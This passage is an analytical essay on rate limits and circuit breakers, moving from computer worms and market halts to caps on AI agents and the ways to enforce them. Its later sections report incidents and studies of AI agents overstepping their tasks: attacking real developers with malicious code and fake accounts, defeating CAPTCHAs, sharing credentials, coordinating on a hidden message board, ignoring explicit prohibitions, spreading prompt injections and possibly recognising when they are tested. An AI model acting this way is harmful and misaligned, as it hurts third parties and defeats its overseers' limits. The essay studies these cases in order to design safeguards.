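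They describe throttling as a way to slow an outbreak, not end it. In the branching model, it lengthens T but doesn't change R, at least until the queue fills and the machine is cut off. The delay still helps a great deal against worms, because software companies can use it to write and distribute a fix.

An alternative is to protect only the best-connected machines or people, but unlike a rate limit, this requires a map of who is connected to whom. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that stopping an epidemic in a network of address books at a large university would mean protecting about 10% of users, starting with the best connected. In a network of emails exchanged by people in a corporate department, it would take about 87%. A worm's author can also choose which network to use, for example by taking addresses from old messages instead of the address book.

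Later designs for the throttle put the limit in different places. HP built one into network equipment. According to a manual, *Virus throttle security*, it checked connections between sections of a network, so it would have missed a worm spreading within one section. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* instead proposed a throttle on the server that every message passes through. This would be relatively easy to build, and it would cover all users because none of them would have to install anything.

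### Limiting the total instead of the rate

A slow worm can stay under any rate limit that ordinary users would tolerate. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposes limiting the total number of different addresses a machine can contact over several weeks, at any speed.

Their argument uses the same branching process that describes sharing on social networks. Suppose a worm picks addresses at random, a fraction p of addresses belong to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine can try M addresses before its allowance runs out. Each infected machine then infects M × p others on average, so

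R = M × p

The worm is certain to die out if R is at most 1, which means that M is at most 1/p.

The Code Red worm of 2001 had about 360,000 vulnerable targets among the 2³² possible internet addresses (about 4.3 billion), so the largest safe value of M was 11,930. For SQL Slammer, which had about 120,000 targets, it was 35,791. Sellke and colleagues argue that few ordinary computers come near such totals, and they checked this against traffic records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

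With M set at 10,000, Code Red's R would have been 0.84, and each initial infection would have led to an average of about six infected machines in total. Sellke and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that the worm would have infected fewer than 360 machines. The actual worm infected more than 359,000 in under 14 hours.

By comparison, a limit of one new connection a second would let an infected machine try 11,930 addresses in 3.3 hours. After that, R would exceed 1, meaning each infected machine would infect more than one other on average. A rate limit gives people time to intervene, but a limit on the total number of new connections can end the outbreak even if nobody does.

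The cap on total contacts has to be much lower if a worm chooses its targets well. Sellke and colleagues' results apply to worms that guess at random, like Code Red, whose guesses succeeded about once in 12,000 tries. If a program worked from a contact list and one attempt in 20 succeeded, the safe cap would be only 20 contacts, and ordinary users would notice a limit that low. The allowance also has to renew eventually, and an infected machine that nobody has cleaned by then can start spreading the worm again.

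### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Trading programs react to one another's orders, which can produce a cascade of selling even though the programs don't copy themselves. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered quickly and ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The sequence began in the market for the E-mini, a contract on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., when investors were already nervous. Buyers were withdrawing at the same time, and standing offers to buy shares in a fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level.

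At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades, according to IFM (2011). Selling pressure then eased and prices recovered, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and leading to the recovery. The regulators largely agreed. In their report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), they concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

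I find this plausible, since five seconds is a long time for a trading program. But it was only one pause, and it began just as the contract hit its low for the day. A safeguard that responds to extreme prices will often come just before a recovery, whether or not it causes one. Advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

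The pause also applied only to the E-mini futures contract. A second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time, as many traders withdrew at once. Some trades went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that dealers post to meet their obligation to quote, without expecting anyone to accept. Pausing the E-mini did not directly prevent these trades.

The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, responded by working with the exchanges to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far. A later system, Limit Up/Limit Down, sets a price band for each share and prevents trades outside it. The band moves with the share's recent price, so it restricts sudden price changes much more than gradual ones.

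### Four halts in March 2020

The United States also halts trading in all shares at once when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. Before 2020, a market-wide halt had occurred only once, in 1997, according to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight*.

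In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the market reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days. The table uses the timeline in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

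On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. But a halt is meant to give buyers and sellers time to find each other and agree on prices in an orderly way, not to stop prices from falling on bad news. Closing prices are therefore weak evidence of whether the halts worked.

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own rules. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an international trade body, found that after trading resumed, returns stabilised on average and selling pressure eased.

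*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study's overall assessment was that the halts helped. Every US share stopped trading at the same time, so no study could compare halted shares with similar ones still trading in the same market.

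The halts also showed that the limits on futures and shares did not match. On three of the four days, E-mini futures had fallen 5%, their overnight limit, before shares opened. CME later widened that limit to 7% to match the one for shares. During a 15-minute halt, futures now resume trading five minutes before shares do, to give share traders some prices to go by.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

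China's market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on 4 and 7 January 2016, in its first week of operation, and the authorities withdrew it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

The thresholds were probably part of the problem. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next morning. In the US system, the 15-minute halts begin at 7%, and the market has to fall by another 13 percentage points before it closes for the day.

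Economists expect a "magnet effect" when traders think a circuit breaker is about to halt the market. They may rush to sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold, so the breaker itself makes a halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With a breaker, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as prices approach the threshold, which speeds up the approach. The paper's data on real markets support these predictions. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang had already found that a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

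*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found something similar when two limits overlapped. It examined shares with individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings became six times stronger when the whole market was within three percentage points of a halt. But few shares hit their ceilings, so the estimate is fragile.

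The strongest evidence against the magnet effect comes from short trading interruptions. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 interruptions on two large European trading venues. As prices approached the threshold, trading, volatility and order aggressiveness gradually declined, and after a fall, prices turned back slightly. The WFE's research on March 2020 also found that traders tended to hold back just before the US halts.

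A magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, is difficult to test for because prices that reach a threshold have usually been moving quickly already. An acceleration just before the halt could look like such a rush even if nobody knew the threshold. Clapham's study deals with this better than most because some of its thresholds were public and others were secret. A magnet effect should appear mainly when traders know the threshold, but the results were the same for both.

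Both sets of results may be right. Being unable to trade one stock for a few minutes costs very little, so traders have little reason to rush. Being unable to trade anything until tomorrow could be very expensive, particularly for someone who has borrowed money to invest. The US halts don't fit this explanation perfectly, since they stopped the whole market and traders still didn't rush, but they lasted only 15 minutes and prices were far from the threshold that would have closed the market for the day.

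The design of the trigger may also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a breaker based on price pulls the market towards its threshold, and that one based on volatility weakens this effect. Designers of the proposed virality circuit breakers for social media would face the same choice, since a breaker could trigger when a post's reach hits a fixed total or when the post spreads too fast.

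### Limits built into agent software

Software for AI agents now includes controls that resemble both the throttle and the trading halt. An unusually detailed example is Agentic Workflows from GitHub, a website where programmers store and work on code. It starts an AI agent automatically when something happens in a project, such as someone reporting a bug. The agent might write a comment, open a new report or hand part of the work to another agent, and any of these could in principle start more agents.

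GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the safeguards against such runaway chains.

| Control | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Reports and comments that an agent creates do not start other workflows | Always on |
| Assignments of work to another agent | At most 1 |
| Starts of another workflow | At most 1 |
| Delay between assignments | 10 seconds, cannot be turned off |
| Delay between starts of workflows | 5 seconds, cannot be turned off |
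| Agents running at once | 1 per AI engine |
| Length of an agent's run | 20 minutes |
| Human approval for sensitive actions | Only if the project's owner sets it up |
| Limit on how often one user can start workflows | Only if the owner sets it up |

The first control is the strongest because it removes a route completely. If an agent's comment can't start another agent, R along that route is zero, no matter how many comments the agent writes.

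The next two allow a chain but stop it from branching. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The tenth generation of such a chain would have 59,049 agents. With a maximum of one, each generation would have a single agent. This caps R at 1, so the total number of agents grows linearly, but the chain doesn't have to end. Ending it depends on other controls, such as an optional deadline after which a workflow stops running. An owner can raise the maximum to three with one line of text, although the rule of one agent at a time should still prevent thousands from running together.

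The delays are much too short for a person to notice a problem and step in. They apply between one assignment and the next, so they hardly matter when the maximum is one, and they add up to about 40 seconds if an owner allows five. GitHub says they are there to prevent bursts and spread the load on its systems, and they should do that.

Human approval closes that gap for the actions it covers. The owner names reviewers, and the workflow cannot take a covered action until one of them agrees. GitHub recommends this for actions that affect live systems or other projects. A project that starts hundreds of workflows a day would need many reviews, and people who see the same request all day tend to approve it without reading it.

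The limit on users can be set to between one and ten runs per period, and the default period is an hour. Unless the owner changes the settings, everyone with permission to edit the project is exempt. This is convenient for the team, and the limit is still a reasonable defense against outsiders who try to flood a project with requests, but an attacker who takes over a team member's account is exempt too.

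All of these controls should be harder to ignore if the agent has permission only to read and must send any change as a request to a separate system, which checks it against the limits before acting. The limits then don't depend on the agent following its instructions. The written rules on Moltbook did depend on that, and many of them had no clear effect.

GitHub's documentation explains how the controls work but gives no figures for how often chains of agents ran out of control before the limits existed, or how often a limit now stops one.

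### Proposals for limits across many agents

GitHub can enforce its rules because everything happens on its own systems. No single company has that control over an agent that runs on its owner's computer and uses several websites. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026) proposes limits for such agents. The draft circulated in March 2026 among community groups of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. It is open for comment and is not an official position of any of the groups.

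Di Maio is mainly concerned with agents that together cause harm even though each behaves as its owner intended. Suppose 10,000 agents with similar settings see the same accusation against someone, and each sends that person one message. The person receives 10,000 messages, but no agent has sent enough to trigger an ordinary rate limit.

The draft therefore puts limits in three places. The first is the agent itself, which would have an hourly limit on posts and messages. It would pause and notify its owner if it contacted the same person or organisation too often in a short time, and it would need permission to be active on more than a certain number of platforms at once. This last rule caps the reach of the agent instead of the message.

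The second place is the gateway, the software that connects agents to outside services. A gateway can count its agents' combined actions and slow them if the total is too high, whatever their individual settings. It can also check whether many of them are acting on the same target. This is the draft's main defence against the 10,000 messages, but each gateway can monitor only its own agents. If the agents sending the messages were spread evenly over 1,000 gateways, each gateway would handle ten messages, which might not look unusual.

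The third is a network-wide breaker, a shared emergency signal that would make participating agents ask their owners before every outgoing action. Di Maio proposes that a vote among interested parties should authorise it for a limited time, and asks what would prevent its misuse. A vote would also usually be too slow for an outbreak like SQL Slammer, which infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes according to an estimate cited by Twycross and Williamson. The voters would probably have to agree on an automatic trigger beforehand.

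Joining the monitoring network would be voluntary, although agents that opted out would be publicly marked as outside it. The throttle experiments suggest that voluntary membership is a serious weakness, since installing throttles on half the machines barely delayed Nimda. People who want to use agents for harassment are also the least likely to join.

An agent might also remove its own limits. Di Maio points to software released in March 2026 that lets an agent rewrite and test its own training code about 100 times overnight. An agent with similar abilities could find that it performs better with a looser limit. The draft would require the limits to be stored where the agent cannot change them, and would require the owner to confirm any change through a channel the agent cannot use. GitHub similarly separates the agent from the system that acts for it.

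Di Maio reports no tests of any of these measures, and the draft leaves most of the numbers unspecified. A 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a wider gap in testing. AI companies already monitor agents and call in a person when certain thresholds are crossed, but mostly for their own agents, one at a time. At the time, no framework required or enabled companies to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. The essay suggests neutral, closed environments for such tests. These would also be a good place to test rate limits, by running the same agents on the same tasks under several limits.

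### Harmful instructions that pass between agents

Prompt injection is a risk well beyond Moltbook. Di Maio cites tests by Cisco's security researchers in which instructions planted in outside content redirected OpenClaw agents without their users noticing. The SIPRI essay warns that attackers could use exchanges between agents to spread computer viruses or disinformation.

A harmful instruction can reach many agents in two ways, which call for different limits. If thousands of agents read the same page, its text can affect them all directly. The number affected depends on how many read the page, so limiting what agents pass on would make no difference. If each affected agent instead repeats the instruction to others, it spreads through a branching process, as a worm does, and limiting how many agents each one can contact reduces R.

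In the second case, the speed depends heavily on how often agents check for messages. Suppose each affected agent passes an instruction to two others, which read it at their next check. The tenth generation would contain 1,024 agents. Reaching it would take 40 hours if agents check every four hours, as Moltbook's first agents did, or five hours if they check every 30 minutes, as agents there did from February 2026. A person might well notice and respond within 40 hours, but is much less likely to do so within five hours overnight.

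That calculation assumes every agent obeys the instruction, but real agents often won't. A useful study would measure how many agents follow an instruction, how many others each one passes it to, and how long that takes, since those numbers determine R and T.

An episode at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly agents can begin acting together, although many of them went looking for help rather than just receiving instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents shared a message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of its first message, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A cap on messages through the agents' approved channels would not have limited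 this board, because OpenAI had not intended it to exist.

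## What carries over from people to AI agents, and what does not

Among people, an extra click makes sharing more tedious, a reminder makes some users consider whether a post is true, and an enforced cap blocks further sharing. AI agents don't get bored, and they may or may not heed a reminder, so these effects don't carry over equally. Enforced caps should carry over best because they work whatever the sender's motives. But an agent that hits a cap may look harder than a person would for a way around it, and agents can do some kinds of harm without spreading content at all.

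### Extra steps without the tedium

In Guriev and colleagues' experiment, expecting one more click reduced the sharing of false tweets by about 13%. After WhatsApp introduced its one-chat rule, the few seconds of effort needed to repeat a forward for a second chat apparently put most users off.

An agent's owner pays for the computing that an extra step requires. If the step makes the agent process 5,000 more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at $1 per million, it costs half a cent. A person earning $20 an hour who spends two seconds on a click loses time worth about 1.1 cents. Prices vary a lot between models, but on these assumptions the step costs the agent's owner about half as much as it costs the person. The person notices the click, though, while the agent's owner sees only a slightly larger bill. X already charges 1.5 cents for a post through its API,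 three times the computing cost in this example. A script that doesn't use a language model costs almost nothing to run through the same step.

Obstacles designed to keep bots out don't reliably stop AI agents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated network. It had given them access to the real internet, and some began acting against real people and organisations. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got past four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

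Some agents did give up, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up the incident for AISI with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack outsiders to complete its task. Three of the eight models tested mostly cited practical barriers when they didn't go through with an attack. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 gave up on using email because a network port was blocked, and on opening a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

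Friction therefore seems to stop an agent only when the agent can't get past it. This defence is weakening, since each new generation of models can get past more. Friction works better when combined with a fixed budget for each run. GitHub ends an agent's run after 20 minutes by default, so a 30-second delay before each post would cap a run at about 40 posts, even if the agent waited out every delay.

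### Reminders and warnings

A few experiments have tested reminders on language models, with very different results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave accuracy reminders to people and to "digital twins" of them, copies of GPT-4.1 supplied with each person's answers to over 500 questions. The reminders made the twins, but not the people, better at telling true news from false. Peng and colleagues found five ways in which twins differ from the people they imitate, one of which is hyper-rationality.

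*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also compared people with models that are now old. Despite the paper's title, highlighting useful information helped people and GPT-4o about equally in one test. People's average score rose from 169 points to 179, and GPT-4o's rose from 163 to 172.

Reminders had much less effect when agents could influence one another. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of six agents, one of which promoted an invented claim. The other five exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared set of web pages. Any agent that accepted the claim added an article supporting it to those pages. After ten rounds, 84.4% of the five agents' final answers accepted the claim.

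| Defence | Final acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, added from round 6 | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent from round 6 | 27.8% |

The reminder reduced agents' acceptance of false claims by about 6%. Among people, reminders reduced false sharing by 9% to 10% in surveys and by 2.6% on Facebook, so the effect on agents was similar in size, although accepting a claim is not the same as sharing it. The corrections worked far better, but someone had to know which claim was false first. The figures for agents match the paper's results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and a stronger model might respond better to a reminder.

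It is harder for a warning to work when an agent is in the middle of a task. In the most serious run of AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the agent treated the maintainer as part of the simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run from just before the attack, with simulated websites in place of real ones. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited that summary to add as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run.

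This happened even though the model could draw the right conclusion. When the researchers stopped the task and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm.

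An explicit order worked much better than information. When the researchers also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% failure rate is far too high for a safeguard, but no reminder given to people has come close to a reduction of that size. A sharing prompt for agents should therefore state a prohibition instead of inviting reflection, and there should be a second safeguard for when the agent ignores it.

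Newer models may need less of this. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 1% or less for Anthropic's Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said its tool results were fabricated.

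The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests that a platform would do better to put a prompt's question to a separate model and block the action if the answer is unfavourable. The separate model would need facts that don't come from the agent, because the agent's account can be badly biased. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

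Reputation is another reason people think before they share, and it may be the main one in Guriev and colleagues' results. Moltbook's agents had little reason to worry about theirs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments there had received a downvote. The agents' owners have reputations, however, so a rule that makes owners answerable for what their agents do might restore some of this restraint.

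### Caps that the platform enforces

A cap in the platform's software doesn't depend on an agent finding the task tedious or having a conscience. The virus throttle stopped Nimda from leaving a protected machine even though the worm kept attempting to spread. On Moltbook, one study's agents kept running after they reached their limits, but nothing more from them appeared on the site.

AISI's incident is another small piece of evidence. The Record reported that agents in supposedly separate sessions found one another through GitHub and began sharing credentials, and that one wrote advice for the others on how to avoid using up their shared rate limit. The limit evidently affected their behaviour, and because they shared it, running more agents didn't raise the total usage allowed. But few people who reach a limit would organise strangers to make the best use of it.

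The cap also has to cover every route an agent could use to reach people. An agent with an unfinished task has little reason to stop when one route closes, and a 2025 SIPRI essay warned that interacting agents might learn to get around their developers' safeguards.

Limiting messages between agents may achieve little when they have another source of information. Yu and colleagues compared three networks of six agents: one in which every agent could message every other, one in which messages travelled along a branching tree, and one in which the agents formed two communities. In all three, every agent could search the same web pages. For Qwen3-8B, final acceptance stayed between 84% and 86% across the networks. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with 47% when everyone was connected and 34% with two communities. Six agents are too few to test a reach cap properly, but any cap would have to count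 what agents publish as well as what they send.

Removing the source of a claim didn't help much either. When Yu and colleagues withdrew the promoting agent after five rounds, acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the next five, because the agent's articles and the other agents' memories remained. A platform that bans an account for exceeding a limit would also need to remove the account's existing posts.

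### Seeds and speed

An operator can make up for a 20% cut in R from 0.9 to 0.72 by posting 2.8 times as many seeds. For any cut from R₁ to R₂, both below 1, the multiple is

k = (1 − R₂) / (1 − R₁)

An operator who had posted 1,000 seeds before the 20% cut would need to post another 1,800 to restore the total. That would take a person 30 hours at a minute each, while a program could do it for $27 at X's current API fee. Even if a platform abolished resharing, so that R fell from 0.9 to zero, the operator could restore the total by posting ten times the original number of seeds.

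This assumes that the extra seeds do as well as the original ones. They probably wouldn't, since many would reach the same people and a flood of similar posts is easier to detect. Still, the reduction from lowering R is sure to last only if there is also a limit on seeds.

Speed makes an even bigger difference. The table shows how long a message with an R of 3 takes to reach 1,000 shares in a single generation, and how much extra time a 20% cut in R gives moderators.

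| Time per step | R = 3 | R = 2.4 | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 6.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3.1 hours | 3.9 hours | 48 minutes |
| 55 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 88 seconds |

Moltbook tells its agents to check in every 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment. The last row is close to a worst case, because the first comment comes from the quickest of many agents and commenting is not the same as passing something on. But it shows that the same cut in R gives human moderators a useful hour and a half when people are spreading the content and almost no time when fast agents are.

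A fixed delay, by contrast, should work better on agents than on people, provided the platform enforces it. Suppose a platform holds every onward message for ten minutes. If each step already takes an hour, the time to 1,000 shares rises by a sixth, from 6.3 hours to 7.3. If each step takes 55 seconds, it rises almost twelvefold, from 5.8 minutes to 69. The delay also inconveniences people less, because few human conversations depend on forwarding something within ten minutes.

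The extra time helps only if someone uses it to act. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is quick for people but long enough for about 65 steps at 55 seconds each. Automated moderators could respond much faster, so the benefit depends on how quickly they can detect and stop a cascade compared with how quickly agents pass it on.

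### When agents make the same mistake

The branching model assumes that recipients decide independently. If a message goes to 30 recipients who each have a 3% chance of passing it on, R is 0.9. Most messages then get zero, one or two onward shares, and the cascades eventually die out.

Now suppose, as an extreme case, that the recipients are 30 copies of the same model that always react in the same way, so that 97% of messages are passed on by none of them and 3% by all 30. The average R is still 0.9, but for those 3% of messages it is 30, and they spread rapidly. A reminder that lowers the chance of passing a message on by 20% would reduce the share that spreads to 2.4%, but those messages would spread just as fast. A cap of five recipients would still leave them with an R of 5. Only a cap of one, the default GitHub chose for agents that start other agents, would stop the growth.

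Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In Yu and colleagues' fully connected network, agents running GPT-5.5 accepted the false claims 52.3% of the time. If the five agents had decided independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 4% of the claims, but they unanimously accepted 47.5%. Using the same model is only part of the explanation, because the agents also read one another's messages and saw the same search results, and some claims were more believable than others. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors build up when agents treat what others tell them as established fact and store it for later use. Whatever the cause, an R estimated from average behaviour would badly understate the risk.

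AISI's runs show that copies of a model can behave similarly but don't always. Four separate runs of Mythos 5 used public tunnelling services to expose attack tools on the internet without any apparent coordination, iTnews reported. But Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), even though the model and the challenge were the same each time.

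Similarity also helps defenders. If thousands of agents share a weakness, their developer can fix it in all of them with one update, which no one can do for thousands of people.

### Harm that doesn't need to spread

A limit on reach does nothing against a harmful action that is complete in itself. If an agent takes n actions, each with probability p of causing direct harm h, and each harmful action leads to further copies with a reproduction number R below 1, the expected harm is

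n × p × h / (1 − R)

A reach cap lowers R, and a rate limit lowers n. When R is already zero, only n, p and h matter. If h is large, even a small n may be too high.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this description. In AISI's tests, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no real-world harm, but Mythos 5 could have caused some by getting a single malicious code change accepted, and a limit of 100 messages a day would not have stopped it. Anthropic reported that in a separate incident, the same model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. A package like that can reach thousands of machines without anyone forwarding it, because users download it themselves.

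Some caps would still have helped. Mythos 5 used several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, so a limit on creating accounts would have weakened that part of the attack. A rule that a person must approve anything an agent publishes outside the test would have covered both incidents. Cutting off internet access, the tightest reach cap, would also have covered both. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

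### What caps would cost

A uniform cap mostly stops useful activity, because most activity is useful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a limit that removes 20% of actions at random removes 999 useful ones for every harmful one. Facebook users whose feeds contained no reshares knew less about the news. Limits on agents would similarly slow customer service, research and software maintenance, and businesses would press for exemptions.

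Limits could also slow defenders more than attackers. A security agent limited to contacting one new machine a second needs almost 14 hours to patch 50,000 machines, while an attacker may need to find only one that is still vulnerable. But speed isn't always good for defence. SIPRI's essay describes how attacking and defending agents run by rival states could each learn that aggression works and escalate a conflict. A pause would give their governments a chance to step in.

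The third drawback is displacement. When X restricted its API, spammers could turn to browser automation, and an operator who dislikes one company's limits can use an open-weight model or a site without limits. People also move to other platforms, but many don't bother. Since switching takes an agent so little effort, displacement could undo more of the benefit of capping agents than of capping people. A cap would still help the users of the platform that has it.

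Supporters of caps can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a limit needn't treat all actions alike. A limit for agents could ignore repeated contact with people who have already replied, much as the virus throttle let through connections to familiar machines. It could also exempt a security agent's work on its owner's own machines. It could tighten as the number of recipients grows. And it could depend on whether anyone can undo the action, so that an agent may draft and save freely but needs approval to publish software or send money.

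A person could realistically review an agent's requests to create accounts, publish code or write to strangers, because these actions would be a small fraction of any normal run. Requiring approval for everything would be unmanageable. AISI's 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

### What a well-aimed cap would count

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system may use, from "action control", which governs, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A cap is a form of action control, so it should count actions that affect others, not the amount of text an agent reads or writes.

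| What to count | Possible limit | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and organisations contacted for the first time | A weekly total per operator | The service that delivers the messages |
| Agents that one incoming message can set off | One, or none | The software that starts the agents |
| Time before an agent passes a message on | At least ten minutes | The service that delivers the messages |
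| New accounts | A few per operator | The site that issues them |
| Actions that nobody can undo | Human approval | The software library, bank or other service that carries them out |
| Unsolicited messages from agents to one person | A daily total from all senders | The service that delivers the messages |

The numbers are illustrative, because no one has tested limits like these on agents at scale. Some of the limits cap totals instead of speeds, for the reason Sellke and colleagues gave for worms.

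The weekly total and the limit on new accounts apply to the operator, so they depend on knowing which person or company is behind the agents. The last limit in the table works without that knowledge, because a service that delivers at most 20 unsolicited agent messages a day to each person can apply the cap whether they come from one account or 10,000. This would protect the target of a pile-on even if every agent had stayed within its own limit. But an attacker could use up the allowance and crowd out messages the person would have wanted, so the service would have to let people choose which senders get priority.

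Enforcement has to happen outside the agent, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a direct order not to. The receiving service is usually the best place for it, since it can refuse an action no matter what software sent it. The company that runs the model could add a limit across many sites, which no single site can do, but it can't count the activity of open-weight models running on other people's computers.

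### Caps, identity checks and content rules

The best argument for caps is that they limit damage before anyone has identified the problem. A content rule requires someone to recognise the harm first, and nobody at AISI had anticipated that an agent would create fake accounts to pressure a programmer. Caps are also easier to apply fairly than content rules, because they require no judgement about whether a message is true. And they can limit the combined effect of many agents that each behave acceptably, which SIPRI argues safeguards on individual agents can't do.

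Critics can answer that a per-account cap is nearly useless unless the platform can link accounts to their operators, and a platform that can do that can simply ban the operator. The most successful influence campaign OpenAI has reported relied on forged documents, and the most worrying agent incidents involved a few harmful actions, so a rule against forgeries or malicious code addresses the problem more directly. Companies might also adopt a posting limit because it is visible and easy to introduce, and then put less effort into detection.

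This criticism is persuasive for daily posting limits, the most familiar kind of cap, but much weaker for limits on chains of agents and on messages to one person. GitHub can stop an agent's comment from starting another agent without knowing who owns either of them or what the comment says. Identity checks wouldn't stop a harmful instruction from spreading through agents whose owners are all known and have done nothing wrong. Content rules would help only if software recognised the instruction within the few minutes that fast agents might take to pass it on a thousand times.
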